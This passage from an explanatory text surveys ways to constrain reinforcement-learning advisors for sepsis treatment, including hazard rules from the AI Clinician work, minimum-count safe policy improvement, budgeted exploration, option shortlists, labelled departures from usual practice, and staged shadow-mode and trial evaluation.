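A hazard rule forbids or penalizes a specific dangerous action, whether or not experts take it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) sets out four such rules for the AI Clinician, based on expert opinion and earlier research. The rules cover giving too little or too much fluid or vasopressor. Two use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

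| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Data points with this condition | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 54% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
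| More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. It did better than clinicians on three of the rules, and the difference on the rule about giving no fluid was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision in the records. The retrained version recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than clinicians made.

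A perfect copy of the clinicians would have kept all 21,489. An advisor that always recommended the most common choice might have done even worse, since clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time. A KL penalty would not have prevented an improvement here, because abandoning a choice that clinicians make 54% of the time adds only about 0.8 nats of divergence. Designers can therefore easily combine a hazard rule with a KL penalty.

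Retraining removed few of the dangerous recommendations. One likely reason is that the original AI Clinician gave the same advice to every patient in a group with similar measurements, and a group can include patients on both sides of a threshold. A penalty during training also discourages an action without ruling it out. A filter that checked each recommendation against the patient's current measurements would block every dose that broke a rule, though designers would have to decide what the advisor should show instead.

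Some of the clinicians' decisions may have been sensible. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill on other measures, so their clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Other decisions look more like mistakes. Among patients with high blood pressure, clinicians gave very high vasopressor doses more often to those who were sicker, perhaps because these patients had needed the dose earlier and nobody had reduced it. If an advisor's rule is wrong for an unusual patient, the harm is limited because the doctor can still order the treatment.

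Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained system an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians, but these figures deserve little weight. If survival still earned 100 points and death cost 100, as in the original AI Clinician, a value of 0 would mean about half the clinicians' patients died, and 99.5 would mean almost no patients died under the AI. Some of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is also automatic, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The counts of dangerous decisions are more reliable because they don't depend on predicting survival.

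The rules would allow both the doctor's plan and the AI's for the woman with sepsis, whose mean arterial pressure is 58. A narrow constraint should allow both plans when the evidence doesn't favour either. But the rules would also allow the AI to recommend no treatment, because her pressure is three points above the threshold. Medicine has no agreed cut-off for dangerously low pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the AI and clinicians over a range of thresholds. Their list also omits a hazard that they say a finished system should cover, which is giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

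The rule about accumulated fluid can catch a series of ordinary doses that add up to too much, which a limit on each dose would miss.

### Staying close only where data are thin

Hazard rules require someone to anticipate each danger. Another approach lets the advisor depart from practice only where the records contain enough patients to support it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set a minimum number of times each action must appear in the data for each situation. If an action falls below the minimum, the new policy copies the reference policy's probability for it. It then gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

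Suppose the records contain 400 patients like the woman, and the minimum count is 50. The numbers here are invented.

| Treatment for the next hour | Patients | Survived | Doctors' policy | Minimum-count rule | Ratio limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ml of fluid, no vasopressor | 240 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 42% |
| 250 ml, low-dose norepinephrine | 120 | 84% | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| 100 ml, low-dose norepinephrine | 32 | 94% | 8% | 8% | 12% |
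| 100 ml, high-dose norepinephrine | 8 | 50% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

An unconstrained advisor would always recommend the third treatment, based on 32 patients. The minimum-count rule keeps that treatment at 8% and moves everyone who would have received the first treatment to the second. If the hospital later had ten times as many records with the same survival rates, all four treatments would meet the minimum and the advisor would always recommend the third. A KL penalty of fixed strength would not loosen as evidence accumulated.

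In *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus instead limit the ratio between each action's new and old probability, because the error in an action's estimated value is larger for rarer actions, in proportion to one over the square root of the action's probability. The last column of the table lets each probability fall or rise by up to half. The method uses only the ranking of the treatments, so a wildly overestimated treatment gains no more than a slightly overestimated one that ranks first. Under a KL penalty, the gain grows exponentially with the overestimate. But a fixed ratio doesn't loosen with more data either, and it would let the third treatment rise only from 8% to 12% however many patients had done well on it.

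Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their policy is at most slightly worse than the reference policy. The proof is of little practical use for sepsis. With 750 groups of patients, 25 dose combinations, rewards between −100 and 100 and a 1% discount per step, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the loss is at most 10 points would require about 17 billion records of every dose combination in every group, before counting any estimated improvement. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments, which used minimums as low as 5 or 10 records.

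Laroche and colleagues tested the minimum-count rule on a program that had to cross a five-by-five grid, where its moves sometimes took it in the wrong direction. They generated datasets and trained new policies 100,000 times, then looked at the worst 1% of the results. Ordinary training improved on the reference on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because even large datasets contained some moves only once or twice. With the rule, even the worst 1% almost always matched or beat the reference. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary training did worse than the reference on average, while training with the rule did better than the reference.

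The minimum-count rule was too cautious when the reference was poor. In tests where the reference acted almost at random, ordinary training did best, and the rule caught up only with larger datasets. Sarafian and colleagues found the same pattern in a choice between two actions. Switching to whichever action looked better gave better results when the past policy usually chose the worse one, but was risky when it usually chose the better one. How much caution a medical advisor needs therefore depends on how good doctors already are at the decision in question.

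Two extensions make the method fit hospitals better. The original requires the exact reference policy, but a hospital has only records of what doctors did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar guarantees for a reference estimated from such records. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to do at least as well as the reference on each of several goals, and applies this to treating sepsis with fluids and vasopressors. This requirement could stop an advisor from accepting more deaths in exchange for small improvements in blood pressure or dose, which a single combined score can allow.

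None of these methods corrects for confounding. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors gave the high dose mainly to those who looked worse, and 500 patients received each dose. Both doses would easily meet a minimum of 50 patients, and the advisor would recommend the low dose to everyone, although the high dose saved more lives.

### Trying new treatments within a budget

An advisor restricted to well-tested treatments can't learn about other treatments unless someone tries them. In reinforcement learning, trying actions to learn their effects is called exploration, and several methods limit the harm it can do. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the learning system's total results to keep up with those of a reference policy. But a system that has done well for many patients can then take large risks with one and still meet that requirement.

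In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) give each patient a separate budget. At every step, their algorithm estimates how much worse its chosen action might be than following a conservative policy, and adds this shortfall to a running total. Later good choices don't reduce the total. Once it passes half the budget, the algorithm follows the conservative policy for the rest of that patient's treatment. With a budget of 4 points, for example, two experimental doses with possible shortfalls of 1.5 and 1 would end the exploration.

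The conservative policy improves as results come in, so once the system has good evidence for a treatment, it must use that treatment or something almost as good. The algorithm also records where it stopped exploring and resumes there when a later patient reaches the same condition. Otherwise it would use up every budget in the first few hours and never learn about later stages of the illness.

Xu and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulation built from hospital records. Their algorithm learned about as fast as two less restricted algorithms and exceeded the patient budget much less often, though still occasionally.

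The guarantee depends on two assumptions that don't hold in intensive care. One is that a patient can get from any condition to any other, which is false because death is irreversible. The other is that a single experimental action never uses more than half the budget, but one badly wrong dose can kill. The method is more suitable for choosing among treatments that doctors already consider safe. Even then, a hospital that used it would be experimenting on patients, and would need the consent and oversight that a trial requires.

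### Offering several options

When two treatments have nearly the same estimated value, there is little reason for an advisor to recommend only one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a sepsis advisor that shows every treatment whose estimated value is close enough to the best and lets the clinician choose. The clinician can then consider things the reward leaves out, such as side effects or what the patient wants.

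"Close enough" is hard to define because small losses can compound. If a doctor makes ten choices and each gives up 5% of what is still achievable, the patient could end up with 60% of the best possible value. Tang and colleagues therefore judge each treatment on the assumption that the doctor will later pick the worst option from every list. They list a treatment only if its value under that assumption is within 5% of the best. They prove that this keeps the total loss within 5% when patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis model didn't meet these conditions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

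The system was trained and tested on records of 20,940 patients and could suggest only treatments that doctors had given at least five times in the same situation. It listed more than one option in half of the situations. The lists had an estimated value of between 84 and 90, depending on the estimation method, compared with about 92 for the single best treatment and 73 for clinicians. Healthier patients had longer lists, probably because the choice of dose matters less for them.

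For some patients, the lists were strange because the system treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference. Confounding could also produce this result if doctors gave the highest doses to the patients most likely to die. A list protects against a bad recommendation only if the doctor can recognize the better option, and errors in the estimated values can put a harmful treatment on the list.

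People can make better decisions when an AI narrows their options to a shortlist. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. An AI removed the moves it rated worst, and the player chose from the rest. With the best list length, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. The researchers found that length by trying many settings, which a hospital could not easily do. Players also couldn't choose a move the AI had removed, but a doctor must be free to choose options outside the list.

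The closest medical test was less encouraging. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a late-2025 experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. Each physician saw, by random assignment, one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

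| What physicians saw | Chose a treatment rated optimal | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better than no advice, but giving a single recommendation was significantly better than listing options to avoid. Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. When given options to consider, they were more likely to pick one of them, whether the list was good or poor. Some disliked having to choose between very different treatments. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

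The options to avoid looked like hazard rules but came from the AI's own estimates and sometimes included good treatments. When the list was poor, the share of physicians who chose something on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A warning can therefore keep doctors from good treatments as well as bad ones, so a list of dangers needs better support than a model's ranking. The experiment judged treatments by experts' ratings, so it can't show which format would help doctors accept a treatment that is better than the experts believe.

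### Labelling a departure

An advisor can also show the usual choice beside its own. For the woman, using the invented numbers above, the screen might read:

- Usual treatment: 500 ml of fluid, no vasopressor. Given to 240 of 400 similar patients, of whom 80% survived.
- Recommended: 100 ml of fluid, low-dose norepinephrine. Given to 32 of 400, of whom 94% survived.
- Reason for the difference: the patient has already received 1.5 litres of fluid.
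- Evidence: past records only. Large trials found no survival benefit on average from less fluid and earlier vasopressors.

This label doesn't block any advice, but it shows the doctor that the advice departs from existing practice and how little evidence supports it. Without the label, a recommendation based on 32 patients looks the same as one based on 3,000. The last line is as important as the others because the survival figures could still mislead a doctor who forgot that the 32 patients may have been healthier to begin with.

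Researchers have tested parts of such a label. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people that compared ordinary explanations of an AI's choice with explanations of how it differed from the choice a person would probably make. People who saw how the choices differed later made better decisions on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This suggests that the label should include the reason for the difference, though the experiment did not test whether doctors can tell good departures from bad ones.

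Doctors were lukewarm about seeing other doctors' doses beside the AI's. After the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, trainees rated its usefulness at 3.0 out of 5, and consultants rated it at 2.4. Both groups rated the AI's explanations lower (2.2 and 2.0). The doctors also considered evidence from randomized trials more important than evidence from past records when deciding whether to use an AI, which supports stating the kind of evidence on the label.

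Showing doctors the usual choice may also push them back towards it. For example, one intensive-care fellow abandoned a plan after learning that almost nobody had chosen it. Designers could reduce this effect by showing the comparison only for decisions where practice already varies. Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians resented AI advice on fairly standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, more than advice on decisions that leave room for judgement, such as how much fluid to give.

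### Loosening the constraint in stages

Designers can start with a narrow range of permitted advice and widen it as evidence accumulates. The usual order is to run the system silently, then show doctors its advice, then compare patients' outcomes in a randomized trial. Imperial College London has planned this sequence for the AI Clinician.

The first study, XP1, uses shadow mode, in which the system makes recommendations for real patients that their doctors don't see. According to Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the study would compare the AI's doses with the doctors' doses for an estimated 15 patients at two National Health Service trusts. The second study, XP2, would show recommendations at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants,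 counting both doctors and patients, and describes the study as preparation for a large randomized trial.

Neither study has results on its registry page. The registry lists XP1 as enrolling and XP2 as not yet enrolling, although Imperial describes XP1 in the past tense in its plan for XP2. Eight years after the AI Clinician was published, these studies therefore provide no evidence on whether its advice helps patients.

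Shadow mode can show whether the software receives the right measurements and how often it breaks a hazard rule, but not whether departures work, because no patient receives them. It also needs more than a few patients. If the software made 18 recommendations for each of 15 patients and none was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as about 1.1%, even if we treat all 270 as independent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe recommendations in a row. A system that passed could reasonably start showing doctors advice within the range of current practice, including treatments that only a minority of doctors use.

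Once doctors see the advice, researchers can learn how it changes treatment. In XP2, Imperial College London plans to ask doctors whether each dose seems appropriate, whether it will change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. It will also record how often the system fails or lacks data. These are sensible measures of safety and feasibility, but agreement should not be the test for widening the range, since doctors may agree simply because the advisor recommends what they already planned. It would be more useful to show that doctors stop the advisor's clear errors, that they give reasons for other refusals, and that those reasons don't reveal that the system lacked information it should have had. The range could then widen to include departures from usual practice that have support from outside the records, such as a trial or a well-understood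 mechanism.

Departures from expert practice that are supported only by past records need a randomized trial. Imperial's team estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a tenth. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about 9,500 patients for a 90% chance of detecting that reduction.

Researchers could make better use of those patients by comparing a tightly constrained version of the advisor with a looser one, and enrolling only patients for whom the two versions disagree. Suppose they disagree about one patient in five, and the looser version's advice cuts the risk of death for those patients from 30% to 27%. A trial of just those patients would need to enroll about 9,500. A trial open to everyone would need about 240,000, because four-fifths would receive the same advice from both versions. Designers could also use the smaller trial's results to decide whether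 to loosen the constraint.

A good trial result should widen the range of advice allowed only for the kinds of patients and doses in the trial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes an advisor whose policy, on past records, had an estimated value about 3 points higher than doctors' decisions overall. Among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied most, it scored 1.4 points lower than the doctors, though that gap could be due to chance. The advisor's advantage was significantly smaller for these patients than for the rest. If designers had loosened the constraint for everyone based on the overall result, they would have given the advisor the most freedom with the patients for whom its advice was least reliable.
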